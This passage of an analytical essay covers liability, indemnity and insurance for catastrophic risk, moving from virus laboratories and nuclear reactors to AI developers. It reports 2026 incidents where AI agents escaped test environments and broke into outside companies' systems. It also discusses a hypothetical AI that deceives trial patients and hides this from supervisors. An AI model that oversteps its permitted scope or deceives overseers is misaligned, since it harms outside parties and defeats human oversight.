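Suppose instead that the state charges a fee equal to the expected loss above $500 million. The fee is $9.95 million without the system and $4.975 million with it. The system now saves the laboratory $4.975 million in fees and $25,000 in expected damages, so the laboratory buys it.

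| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost without the system | Expected yearly cost with it, before paying for it | Does the $3 million system pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity, laboratory worth $1 billion | $100,000 | $50,000 | No |
| No indemnity, company worth over $100 billion | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Free cover above $500 million, either owner | $50,000 | $25,000 | No |
| Fee that falls when the system is running, either owner | $10 million | $5 million | Yes |
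| Same fee with or without the system, either owner | $10 million | $9.975 million | No |

The table is based on two assumptions: liability is strict, and victims can always trace the leak. Under these assumptions, free indemnity makes the rich company careless but changes nothing at our laboratory, which would not have bought the system anyway. The usual warning about moral hazard therefore applies mainly to organisations that could have paid for the disaster themselves.

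The last two rows differ only in whether officials can tell if the system is running. If they can't, they have to charge the same fee either way, as an insurer would. They can't rely on the laboratory's word, because it could claim the discount and skip the system. But inspectors don't have to visit every year. If they check one year in ten, a fine of about $30 million for a false claim makes lying unprofitable. A laboratory worth $1 billion can pay that, so the fine works even if the laboratory could never pay for the accident itself.

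A private insurer would do little of this checking. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes for Regulation* argues that insurers can set and monitor safety standards at least as well as governments. That is plausible when the insurer could lose a lot, but one covering only our laboratory's first $500 million would save $25,000 a year by getting the second system installed, barely enough to pay for an inspector's visits.

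Setting the fee is harder, because nobody knows that the risk is 1 in 10,000. The proposal for government insurance of AI developers would set its fee by surveying experts. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* explains that raising the fee for loan guarantees to cover expected losses can drive away the safest borrowers, leaving the state with the riskiest ones. If the scheme were voluntary, laboratories that thought themselves safe would likewise decline expensive cover, so the state would probably have to make it compulsory.

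A fee that makes the laboratory careful also removes the subsidy. The high-value experiment described earlier earns the laboratory only $2 million a year, so it could not afford a $4.975 million fee. If the state charged no fee and instead required the second system, the experiment would go ahead, but so would the low-value one that does more harm than good. As under strict liability, a larger grant could allow the high-value experiment to go ahead, provided it didn't simply refund the fee.

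Horst argues more favourably for limiting liability. In his model, regulators can't demand much safety spending from a firm that is already close to shutting down. Capping the firm's liability frees money that regulators can make it spend on safety, so a cap can increase output and reduce accidents. This works only if the firm would otherwise face substantial liability, but indemnity would free just $50,000 a year at our laboratory, a sixtieth of the price of the second system.

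### When the state shares control of the danger

Brennan and colleagues argue for indemnity because rocket companies and the government produced the risk together, a reason separate from subsidies or missing insurance. When they wrote, private companies built rockets, but the Air Force ran most launches, and its officers could destroy a rocket that strayed off course.

In their model, the company spends c_L on care and the government spends c_G. Both kinds of spending reduce x, the damage to outsiders. The best outcome for society minimises

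expected x + c_L + c_G

Under the launch scheme, the company pays for damage up to a threshold M and the government pays the rest. The model leaves out the upper limit on the government's share. If M is $100 million and an accident does $1 billion of damage, the company pays $100 million and the government pays $900 million. The company minimises c_L plus its expected share of the damage, and the government minimises c_G plus its own expected share. Each ignores the part that the other pays, so each has too little reason to be careful. The paper's formula for the company omits the M that it owes when damage exceeds the threshold. Including that term weakens the effect on the company but does not reverse it.

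Brennan and colleagues conclude that the company, the government, or both will take too little care. The company might even take extra care to make up for a careless government, if its precautions affect only accidents below the threshold.

Their preferred rule is full indemnity for a company that has taken due care, and full liability for one that hasn't. The company then takes care in order to qualify for indemnity. The government must pay for all the remaining damage, so it has a reason to run the launch safely and to destroy a stray rocket in time. Splitting liability between them at a threshold gives neither of them that incentive.

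The rule works only if the government can judge the company's care accurately and treats a payout as a real cost. Brennan and colleagues doubt the second condition, since the Air Force doesn't pay the damages from its own budget. Fear of a public outcry might make the Air Force careful anyway, or even too careful. Like negligence, their rule would allow too many launches. It also doesn't support indemnity where the government plays no part in the risk. They argued against extending the scheme to private spaceports where companies would carry out the launch themselves.

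Our laboratory is somewhere in between. The state doesn't run its experiments, but public health officials help determine whether one technician's infection becomes an epidemic. Suppose that better disease monitoring near the laboratory would cost $2 million a year and cut the annual harm that remains after the second system from $5 million to $1 million. A state that had indemnified the laboratory would spend $2 million a year on monitoring to avoid $4 million in losses. If an insurer bore the loss, the state would have less financial reason to pay for the monitoring.

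### What the nuclear promise is worth

If the Price-Anderson cap saves reactor owners very little, it can't have much effect on their behaviour. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated the saving from the premium that owners paid for the first $160 million of cover, which suggests what insurers expected to lose on smaller accidents, and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate for a worst-case accident. Horst gives that estimate as an 8 in 10 million chance each year of $10 billion in off-site property damage.

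They then assumed that the chance of damage above any amount L follows a curve of the form

1 / (1 + e^(a + b ln L))

The two facts determine the two unknowns, a and b. The curve then gives the probability of an accident of each size, and the subsidy is the total expected damage above the cap. The estimated subsidy was $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988.

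Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that the earlier paper had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Horst then found that both papers had left a term out of the formula for the curve. Correcting the formula cut the estimated subsidy to a few thousand dollars.

| Estimate | Yearly subsidy per reactor under the earlier, lower cap | After the 1988 increase |
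|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, as Horst reports them | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Horst, same method with the formula corrected | $33,000 | $3,000 |
| Horst, revised model with a $500 billion worst case | $5.1 million | $3.2 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | No estimate | About $600,000 |

The figures are not all in the same year's dollars, but inflation explains almost none of the spread. Horst's corrected curve isn't believable either, because it implies that each year nearly 7 percent of reactors cause more than $1 million of off-site damage, or about seven accidents among 100 reactors. He therefore revised the model to make accidents rarer. With a worst case of $10 billion, the revised model still gave a subsidy of about $3,000 after 1988. With a worst case of $500 billion, which he chose arbitrarily to allow for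 deaths and injuries, the subsidy was about a thousand times larger.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineering studies instead of premiums to estimate the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of a new plant's electricity. It took the chance of a fatal accident from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia and the likely damage from a model of a release near Philadelphia, counting $5 million for each death. The Office also estimated that a $500 billion accident would happen three times in 100 million years. That risk accounts for only $15,000 of the annual subsidy, so most of the rest presumably comes from other accidents.

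Heyes no longer stands by his own figure. In *Regulation*, he wrote that the true subsidy could easily be ten times larger and that both academic estimates were unreliable at best. He doubts the method's assumption that someone at the insurance company knows the real odds and has set the premium accordingly.

### Whether protected operators take less care

No study cited here shows that American reactors had more accidents because of the cap. In 2002, Heyes found little or no hard evidence on the question. Such evidence is hard to get because the cap has covered the whole industry since 1957 and serious accidents are too rare to compare one period with another. When the city of Toronto and others challenged a similar Canadian law in court, their expert witness, Ralph Winter, testified that limiting liability must make an accident more likely. Asked how much, he said that nobody could give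 a precise figure.

Pooling still leaves a nuclear operator with some incentive to consider the financial cost of its own plant's dangers, although Legal Planet's *Risk, Subsidies, and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues that it leaves none. When Dubin and Rothwell wrote in 1987, a site's insurer could already cut the premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent based on safety performance. An operator also loses its reactor in a serious accident, and Dubin and Rothwell put the cost of cleaning up Three Mile Island at $1 billion, many times what the public received. But an operator's own losses don't reflect the damage it could do to a nearby city.

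The criticism applies better to the industry pool, which charges a safe reactor as much as a dangerous one. Dubin and Rothwell simulated how soon an operator would install new safety equipment that the regulator had ordered without a fixed deadline. They assumed that the equipment cost $17 million at first, got cheaper over time, and cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 to 0.027 percent. When every owner was liable for $5 million after an accident anywhere, the operator waited 3.8 years. Raising the charge to $105 million for everyone shortened the wait by less than five months. Adding a 30 percent discount for reactors with the equipment cut the wait to about six months. These results come from a model rather than real plants, but they suggest that a charge has to depend on safety to have much effect.

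A little evidence comes from nuclear plants. Dubin and Rothwell found that operators whose reactors broke down more often installed a new control-room display sooner. According to Horst, they did not find that plants in densely populated areas responded faster to opportunities to improve safety. This is roughly what one would expect if operators pay for their own lost power but only a fraction of the harm to their neighbours, though regulators' deadlines or differences between plants could also explain it.

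The clearest test of free state cover comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to show they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that charged safe and leaky stations the same price. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher petrol tax, while Michigan closed its own and left owners to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks likely to leak.

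*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in Michigan with those in neighbouring states that kept their funds. The share of tanks that leaked in Michigan fell by more than 20 percent relative to those states, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and saved around $400 million in cleanup costs. Owners had closed or replaced old tanks before they leaked. The comparison is unusually good because nearly every owner used the state fund while it existed, so careless owners had not selected themselves into the cheaper cover.

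Yin and colleagues suggest that state funds could also charge by risk, and their study doesn't show that only private insurers can do so. In a separate article, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) explain why fines after a leak are not enough for small stations, which may be unable to pay them.

However, Viscusi cites evidence from another field that limiting liability may reduce deaths. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd studied American states that limited tort damages between 1981 and 2000, and linked the reforms to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road accidents. One possible explanation is that lower liability kept useful products and services available. If so, protecting an activity from lawsuits can save lives when the activity itself saves lives. This might apply to vaccine research, but it would not apply to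 an experiment with a small benefit and a large risk.

Fuel tanks are also much easier to insure than virus laboratories. Thousands of tanks leak every year, so insurers can learn which kinds fail, and an inspector can check whether a tank is bare steel or fibreglass. Insurers have no comparable record of escaped viruses. A state that indemnified laboratories could still charge more to those missing a containment system, as Michigan's insurers charged more for old steel tanks, but it would have to guess how much more.

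## Suing the developers of advanced AI

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test broke into the computers of outside organisations. One was an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out a task by taking many steps on its own, such as running code or logging in to websites. It escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Google said its Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, after finding information online and guessing credentials. These were laboratory accidents because they happened while developers were studying the models, not while customers were using them.

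The European Union regulates such models under its AI Act, and its AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, with some arguing that its research exemption covers this kind of testing. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that the developer meant to keep in a closed environment, but that ended up inside a real company, doesn't clearly fit either category. If the Act applies, the developers could face fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those fines would not compensate the victim companies.

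American tort law has no general exemption for research. In September LASST, the non-profit that filed briefs in the New York pathogen cases, sued OpenAI in California over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST relies on the state's law against computer hacking. It also cites a newer law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. California brought its own case in November; Hugging Face is not a plaintiff in either. OpenAI replied that the state appeared to be singling it out, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

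### What tort law covers before a sale

People injured by a defective product can often sue its maker without proving carelessness. But this branch of tort law, called products liability, applies only when somebody has sold or otherwise distributed the product. Ramakrishnan points out that it therefore misses much of the danger from AI development, including accidents with models that a developer uses only internally. The table applies his analysis to six ways a model could injure an outsider. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

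| What happens | Does products liability apply? | Does negligence apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the weights from the developer and misuses the model | No | Yes |
| A foreign power intercepts the weights on their way to a government for testing | No | Yes |
| The developer lends a dangerous model to a tester without checking who works there | No | Yes |
| A model in use inside the company harms somebody outside it | No | Yes |
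| The developer publishes the weights with no commercial motive | Almost certainly not | Yes, unless a court makes an exception |
| A chatbot on sale to the public harms its user | Yes, if the court counts it as a product | Yes |

Courts sometimes hold a careless company liable for what a criminal did with its property. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that anyone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A court could treat the weights of a dangerous model the same way. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. If a terrorist used a stolen copy to make a virus, his victims would cite the anthrax case, while the developer would cite the New York ruling in favour of handgun makers.

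Negligence law has a gap too, because it rarely covers people who have lost only money, as the auctioneers near Pirbright discovered. If a model keeps breaking into a company's database without damaging anything, the company may spend heavily on finding out what happened and securing its systems, yet recover nothing in negligence. LASST avoids this problem by suing under the hacking law.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts close the gap by borrowing from criminal law and from the law on deliberate wrongs such as fraud. Developers would then have a duty to take care that their agents do not act in ways that would be criminal or fraudulent for a person. He finds some support in a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for supervising an employee badly, even though they had lost only money. The bank had reason to suspect the employee, and developers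 have similar reason to suspect their agents because they have seen models behave deceptively in tests.

### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

His main argument, from external benefits, applies to an AI's individual answers as well as to whole projects. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a year about doses of a common medicine. The answers are worth $5 million to users beyond what they pay, and earn the developer $500,000. Once a year, an answer that was reasonable to give contributes to an injury costing $2 million. Society gains $3.5 million a year from the answers, but a strictly liable developer loses $1.5 million and will train the model to refuse such questions. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing and keeps answering. As with the laboratory, a general subsidy wouldn't change the strictly liable developer's decision to refuse.

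Most users pay a flat subscription or nothing at all, so the developer earns little extra by letting the model answer a risky question. This weakens the objection that the developer could charge users more because they are its customers.

Some advocates of strict liability would limit it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have generally imposed it on people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. He also thinks the line would be hard to draw, because a model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break in or help the owner repair them. The distinction depends on how much harm the model is likely to do, which courts already consider in negligence cases.

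These objections carry less weight for accidents during testing. A developer that runs its own model in its laboratory is the user, not the seller. Nobody outside the laboratory has received useful answers from the model yet, although the public may benefit later from the test results. A legislature could make developers strictly liable for escapes from test environments without giving them a reason to make chatbots less helpful.

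Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, argues that negligence law doesn't cover the decision to release a model. If nobody knows how to prevent the model's dangerous behaviour, a claimant can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks that defence would invite punitive damages. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

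He is probably right about chatbots that harm their users, but it is less certain that he is right about internal research. The judges in the New York pathogen cases gave weight to the value of biomedical research in general, and other judges might do the same for AI research.

Ramakrishnan also draws on the point that strict liability works badly when damages would bankrupt the defendant. In one version of his example, a developer worth $800 billion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion after a cautious release and $5 trillion after a more profitable one. Under strict liability, the developer expects to lose $8 billion either way, so it chooses the profitable release. Under negligence, it expects to lose nothing from the cautious release if a jury would find that release reasonable, which makes caution worth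 up to $8 billion. The company's lawyers can then argue for good safety practices as protection against ruin. Negligence loses some of this advantage if juries would blame any developer after a loss of that size.

Causation is a harder problem for Ramakrishnan's position. Suppose a developer skipped some safety tests and its model later gave dangerous advice. The injured person must show that the missing tests would have prevented the injury, and Weil argues that this is difficult because nobody can trace how a model arrived at its answer. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the standard of proof for people injured by obvious carelessness. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could say whether a search would have saved him, but the court held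 the shipowner liable in full.

This answers part of the objection. Courts may well be lenient about whether better testing would have helped, but the victim of a cyberattack must also show which model the attacker used, whereas in the sailor's case the ship was known.

### When the model's behaviour is evidence enough

Proving that an AI developer was careless takes experts, and many of the best work for the developers or used to. Independent testing groups depend on the same companies for access to models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction rule, under which a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to a jury, and win, without any other evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

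Courts already make a similar inference about the kinds of accident that ordinarily happen because somebody was negligent. The hard part is defining a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests two tests: whether the behaviour would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, and whether it violates a clear expectation of safety held by users or outsiders.

An agent that escapes from its test environment and hacks another company would meet both tests. The Gemini incident is less clear under the first, because Google said the model had treated the credentials as within the scope of the exercise. A human tester who made that mistake honestly might not have committed a crime. The second test fits this incident better, since companies that never agreed to take part in an exercise can expect not to be affected by it.

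The rule gives claimants much of what strict liability would, while a careful developer can still try to persuade the jury that it did nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan is also open to a narrow form of strict products liability for the worst malfunctions. But he worries that it would direct juries to the wrong questions, because judges usually ask them whether a product's design was defective, when the real failure may have been rushed testing or an employee who ignored an alarm.

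Products liability also tends to judge a product's safety by what its customers expect. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the manufacturer of fertiliser used in a bomb, partly because the fertiliser was as safe as a farmer would expect. An AI model may likewise satisfy a biologist who buys access to it, even if it could help somebody else start a pandemic.

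### How lawsuits discourage developers from looking for danger

Ramakrishnan's most serious criticism is that both negligence and strict liability give developers a reason not to study the dangers of their models. Such research creates records that plaintiffs can use to show that a model caused their injuries or that the company knew the risk. Evidence that the company knew can also lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced the same incentive, but he argues that it matters more for AI because the developers employ so many of the people who understand the technology, and the rest of society relies on them to find its dangers.

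The incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. If customers use the model on the developer's servers, server logs can show who did what. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and no logs exist, so the riskier release also leaves less evidence. Under negligence, a jury might punish the developer for choosing that release without a good reason, but under strict liability the choice itself would carry no penalty.

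A lawsuit can also make a company more reckless before the verdict. A developer that expects to lose and go bankrupt has little left to lose, so it may rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

In 2026, OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face incident and within months faced two lawsuits over it, which might lead other developers to disclose less. Silence would hardly have protected OpenAI, because Hugging Face published its own technical account in July. Developers are more tempted to hide an accident when it has no outside victim, for example when staff stop an agent just before it escapes. Such incidents may be the most useful for learning how to prevent a disaster.

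Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer failed to look for a harm or disclose it, or hired no independent investigators. Directors who had neglected such investigations could be personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that this would be enough, because a developer would owe the extra damages only if somebody sued it successfully, so it might still benefit from hiding the evidence. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks, and that officials or independent experts must check their work before anyone is hurt.

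### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil (2024) observes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Governments can tax carbon dioxide because every tonne does roughly the same damage, but the danger from an AI model depends on choices that outsiders can't easily see. He would therefore make developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause. He argues that negligence law requires developers only to follow established safety practices, whereas strict liability gives them a reason to invent better ones. Better practices matter because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe.

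He would also require liability insurance, with the amount rising as models acquire more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover it alone. This would give a more cautious company, the insurer, a say in the decision. To cover accidents like those of 2026, the requirement would have to begin before deployment, during training or testing.

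Neither measure deals with a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil also proposes punitive damages in smaller accidents that suggest something much worse could have happened. He imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers, it deceives or pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total.

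The jury decides that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing an average of $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each of the 100 patients receives $20 million in punitive damages and $100,000 in compensation. The developer pays $2.01 billion for an accident that did $10 million of harm, because it also pays for the larger risk it took.

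### Problems with the formula

Weil recognises that American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and that they dislike awards many times larger than the harm. State courts or legislatures could change the first rule, but the US Constitution limits the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. Weil's formula requires an award of 200 times the compensation. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation would give the patients $90 million, less than 5 percent of what the formula requires.

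The Supreme Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Almost all of Weil's $2 billion reflects danger to such people. He could reply that the award is a charge for risk rather than a punishment for injury. But a state that wanted to collect this money might do better to tax the risk in advance, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest for other catastrophes.

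Another difficulty is that the punitive damages depend on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. They would be $200 million if the jury put the chance at 0.02 percent, and $20 billion at 2 percent. Weil answers that regulators need the same estimate to decide how strict their rules should be, and must make it before seeing the model fail. This is a fair reply, though a jury that has just heard about a frightening accident may guess too high.

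The formula also covers the whole risk only if every dangerous deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If some don't, the court has to raise the award to make up for them.

| Share of dangerous deployments that lead to a successful lawsuit | Expected punitive damages per deployment, at $2 billion a case | Award needed to cover the full risk |
|---|---|---|
| All | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $200 million | $20 billion |
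| 1 in 100 | $20 million | $200 billion |

An award of $200 billion could bankrupt many developers, which is the problem Weil set out to avoid. He accepts that his approach works badly if developers don't expect near misses. The incidents of 2026 are encouraging in this respect, since three leading developers disclosed break-ins within a few months. But those were warnings about hacking, and if a model helps a terrorist make a virus, there might be no comparable warning before the virus spreads.

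Developers could also respond by preventing only the small accidents. Suppose 1 in 10 deployments leads to a small accident and a $2 billion award, so a developer expects to pay $200 million per deployment. A $5 million filter would prevent 90 percent of the small accidents but wouldn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. Better controls would halve both risks for $50 million. The developer buys the filter, which cuts its expected damages to $20 million. Adding the controls would halve both the chance of an award and its size, but this would save only another $15 million, so the developer doesn't buy them, even though they would reduce the expected cost of catastrophe by $1 billion. Without the filter, the controls would have saved the developer $150 million and been worth buying.

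Weil concedes that the cheapest ways of preventing ordinary accidents may do little to prevent the largest ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. Courts could reserve punitive damages for accidents whose best remedies would also reduce the larger danger. That would remove the reward for installing the filter, but developers would not be charged for the catastrophic risk in other cases. Courts would also have to know which remedies work against a disaster that has never happened.

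### Whether tort should be central or fill gaps

Weil was replying to an article in Lawfare by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. By his account, they saw tort law mainly as a stopgap until governments introduced proper regulation. They doubted that it could deal with very large harms, feared that strict liability would hold back innovation, and thought courts might develop the law too slowly. They also worried that some developers would carry on despite the threat of lawsuits.

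Weil answers the last two points with legislation. A statute could set out the rules before the first disaster, and compulsory insurance would restrain a developer that underestimated the danger. He also argues that regulation would harm innovation at least as much as liability would for the same gain in safety. Officials know less about the technology than the developers do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. They can enforce known precautions but are badly placed to make companies discover new ones.

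The two sides also disagreed about the Price-Anderson Act, which van der Merwe and his co-authors suggested might be a good model. Weil thinks a cap on liability makes more sense for reactors than for AI because regulators know how to make reactors safe. He wants AI developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

Weil accepts that liability has limits, and would use direct regulation or other measures against election interference, theft by foreign governments and some of the risks of publishing model weights. If one company's published model helps its rivals catch up, and the competitive pressure leads another company to take fewer precautions, no court will hold the first company liable for the resulting accident. Lawsuits also achieve little against a developer in a country that won't enforce foreign judgments.

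Ramakrishnan has since moved further from Weil. In the Wall Street Journal in September 2024, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and said detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote that such capabilities were now emerging and that regulation was urgent.

The disagreement depends partly on whether small accidents will come before large ones. If they do, a court can learn from a real failure and make the developer pay while the developer can still afford to. If they don't, somebody has to look for the danger in advance, and the threat of lawsuits gives developers reasons both to look and to avoid looking. For research-stage accidents, Ramakrishnan's case for inspection seems stronger, because outsiders can't sue over an escape they never hear about, but an inspector with access to the laboratory could discover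 it.

### What the chatbot cases have settled

The first important American ruling on this kind of AI came in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her teenage son's suicide. A federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases, before a jury had decided whether anyone was careless or whether the chatbot had caused the death.

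The ruling makes it harder for developers to argue that people injured by a chatbot have no claim at all, but it doesn't bind other courts, which have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the cases still under way, a teenager's family alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Ramakrishnan takes such allegations as a sign that claimants will look for evidence of carelessness even when they might win without it.

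The teenagers in these cases used the chatbots, whereas most victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would be strangers to the developer, and a criminal might have started it deliberately. A judge who accepts that a company owes a duty to its young users could still decide, as one in New York did about COVID-19, that it can't owe one to hundreds of millions of strangers. California's new law stops developers from blaming the AI's autonomy, but a claimant suing for negligence must still establish a duty of care.

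## State backing for catastrophic losses from AI

Even if the victims of an AI catastrophe proved their case, there might not be enough money to pay them. In its October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public, the AI developer Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Insurers might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

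Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence about the insurance the company has to buy than about how likely a disaster is, because companies list remote dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which in such a document are normally the company's own promises to cover what customers or partners owe. These promises add to what a disaster could cost the company, whereas a state indemnity would reduce it.

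### What insurers cover now

In September 2026 RAND published a study of the policy terms that American insurers had filed with regulators. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that some insurers exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk and ISO, whose standard forms appear in more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI, though RAND has no data on how many insurers use them. Other insurers, such as Munich Re, sell cover for a model's mistakes. Most have taken no position, so a claim under one of their policies may depend on wording written without AI in mind.

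The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, worries about insurers' AI exclusions. Its paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites building codes as an example of what insurers can achieve. Insurers grade how rigorously each American community enforces its code and set prices accordingly, which gives towns a strong reason to adopt the codes insurers prefer. If insurers stop covering AI, they give up this kind of influence over it.

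The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think such worries are exaggerated. They point out that many existing policies already cover AI losses without mentioning them, and expect explicit cover to grow as cyber insurance did, which began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about a chatbot that gives a customer bad advice. But the growth of cyber insurance is weak evidence that insurers would cover a single accident that costs $100 billion.

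AI also makes it likely that many customers will claim at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 percent of business uses. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 businesses $10 million of cover each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a total loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and hardly ever more than twice that. If all 10,000 rely on the same model and a single flaw in it would cause all their losses at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and owes $100 billion in the other.

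### Compulsory insurance for the losses insurers can bear

Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, published two papers in 2024 that divide AI losses between insurers and the state. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* deals with disasters that private insurers could cover. It proposes special rules for a "Critical AI Occurrence", meaning an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. A legislature might define such an event by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of weapon involved or what was hit, such as a power grid.

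After such an event, the developer would be strictly liable up to a cap. It could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit her own losses, but it would lose most other defences. Its liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue the business using the model. Trout's reason is that developers can prevent these accidents most cheaply. The businesses using the models know less about them than the developers do, and can do less to prevent harm as the models act more independently.

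The argument is weaker when a customer is plainly careless. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI agent run its network and removes the manual override. Exclusive liability would protect that company from its neighbours' lawsuits. Trout and colleagues note in their later paper that exclusivity usually decides only whom the victims may sue, so the developer can still try to recover the damages it paid from someone else. Such claims would give the electricity company a reason to be careful, but they would also bring back some of the litigation that exclusive liability is meant to avoid.

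Trout argues that raising the cap much above something like $200 billion would not improve safety. A developer facing a bill of that size would already be taking the precautions it could, so a higher cap would only raise premiums and reduce AI development. He counts that reduction as a loss because he expects the technology to bring large benefits to outsiders, but someone who thinks the riskiest training should stop would count it as a gain.

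Insurance would be compulsory up to the cap, partly because developers can't pay for the worst accidents themselves. Another reason is a version of the winner's curse, in which the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that underestimate the danger most. They would have to pay a yearly premium for the risk instead of relying on their own optimistic guess about it.

He also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. With no record of past catastrophes, they would have to study how one might happen and inspect the developers. They would probably have to pool their money to offer enough cover. Pooling would also let them pay for safety research without worrying that a competitor would benefit for free.

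The amounts are a problem for this plan. A $200 billion policy would take up nearly a third of the reinsurance industry's 2022 capital, and Trout and colleagues now think losses in the low tens of billions would strain private markets. If insurers covered only the first $20 billion, and the chance of a disaster were 1 in 10,000 a year, they would expect to pay out $2 million a year for each developer, which is too little to justify hiring many inspectors. Insurers would have a stronger reason to inspect if they thought smaller accidents, costing perhaps $1 billion, were much more likely.

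### A fee for each training run

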